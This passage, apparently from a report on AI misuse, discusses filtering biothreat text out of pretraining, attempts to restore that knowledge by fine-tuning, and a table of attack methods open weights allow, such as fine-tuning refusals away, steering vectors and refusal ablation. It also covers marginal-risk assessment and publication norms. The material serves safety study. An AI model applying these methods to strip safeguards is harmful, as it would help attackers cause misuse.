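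### Filtering the training data

Developers can use that limit by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stronger of two filters removed every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The other passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

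The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, which took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Other safeguards for open models, according to O'Brien and colleagues, fail within several hundred steps or fewer. At the same pace, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes.

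Paying for 34 processor-hours is still not much of an obstacle. More importantly, that much computation didn't give the model what it had never learned.

The filtered models still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit Breakers, the training method that redirects harmful activations, reduced this ability, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much, since a person could read the passage directly.

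The experiment was also limited by its small, lightly trained models and by its tests, which used questions about published biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and did not measure anyone's ability to cause harm. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from the biology it did learn. The developer also has to decide before training what to remove.

### Open weights and hosted services

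Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open-weight models apart: more people can get them, users can customise them more deeply, users can run them on their own machines, developers can't take them back, and developers can't easily monitor their use. Deeper customisation makes every method in the table below possible for an attacker, and the last two properties mean nobody can stop the attack once it works.

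| Control | What it allows | With open weights | On a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Rewording and repeating requests | Unlimited and private | Within quotas, and open to monitoring |
| Token probabilities | Combining models, scoring candidate prompts | All of them | None, or only the most likely few |
| Token biases, which add a chosen number to a token's logit | Favouring or suppressing words | Any token | Only if the provider offers it |
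| Fine-tuning | Training refusals away | Any data | Only if the provider offers it, and on its terms |
| Activations | Steering vectors, refusal ablation | All of them | At most, features that the provider selects |

Attackers can target a hosted model even when its weights are private. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 as of January 2024, and that fine-tuning hosted models can weaken their safety training. On Goodfire's hosted steering service, steering with a feature for brand identity produced harmful answers. Each control that a provider adds for honest customers also gives attackers access to another method in the table.

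But the provider can remove such a control for everyone who uses the affected model, as Anthropic did with the option for callers to write the opening of a reply. The developer of an open-weight model can only ask a website to take down the files, which doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

An attacker who chooses an open model gives up some capability. O'Brien and colleagues put the lag between open and closed models at six to twelve months in 2025. Attackers who can accept that lag can avoid the restrictions on hosted services entirely, while those who need the newest model have to rely mostly on text.

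### Marginal risk and the decision to publish

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the useful measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, web search and other existing tools. They assess it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
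3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. In their own trial assessments, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had already made much easier to produce. They made these judgements in early 2024, when models were far weaker, and expected the risks to shift as abilities and defences changed.

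The same steps apply to a steering method. For an open-weight model, the second step has to include fine-tuning, which could already remove refusals, so ablation adds speed and convenience more than a new ability. For a threat that depends on expert knowledge, the fourth step requires evidence that the edited model helps more than a search engine, which a higher attack success rate doesn't provide.

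Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a research method helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-2, when researchers on both sides of the debate over publication were borrowing ideas from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because the maker can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. They contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building.

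Attack research probably favours defenders of hosted models and attackers of open-weight ones, partly because a provider can give every customer the same fix, while each downloaded copy stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it. An owner who wants to misuse the model won't replace it.

Publishing a method only helps people who couldn't have found it themselves but can apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. How many people fall in this zone depends on what is published. A paper on the refusal direction helps people who can write the software, an automated tool helps people who can run it, and a model with its refusals removed helps almost anyone. Researchers can publish the paper without releasing a tool or a model, although a paper often leads someone else to build the tool.

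Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider harms such as faked voices and automated propaganda, which exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion does not by itself justify secrecy.

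Researchers often defend publication by arguing that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field could make it at once. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Young released most of his edited models, partly so that others could test defences on them, and argued that comparable versions were already public. Such versions existed for nine of the ten original models he worked with, but he found none by anyone else for OLMo 2 32B. He released his own versions of that model behind a form that records each person's contact details and approves every request automatically. He completely withheld five models, all versions of Gemma 2 27B, because Google's terms of use might forbid sharing them.
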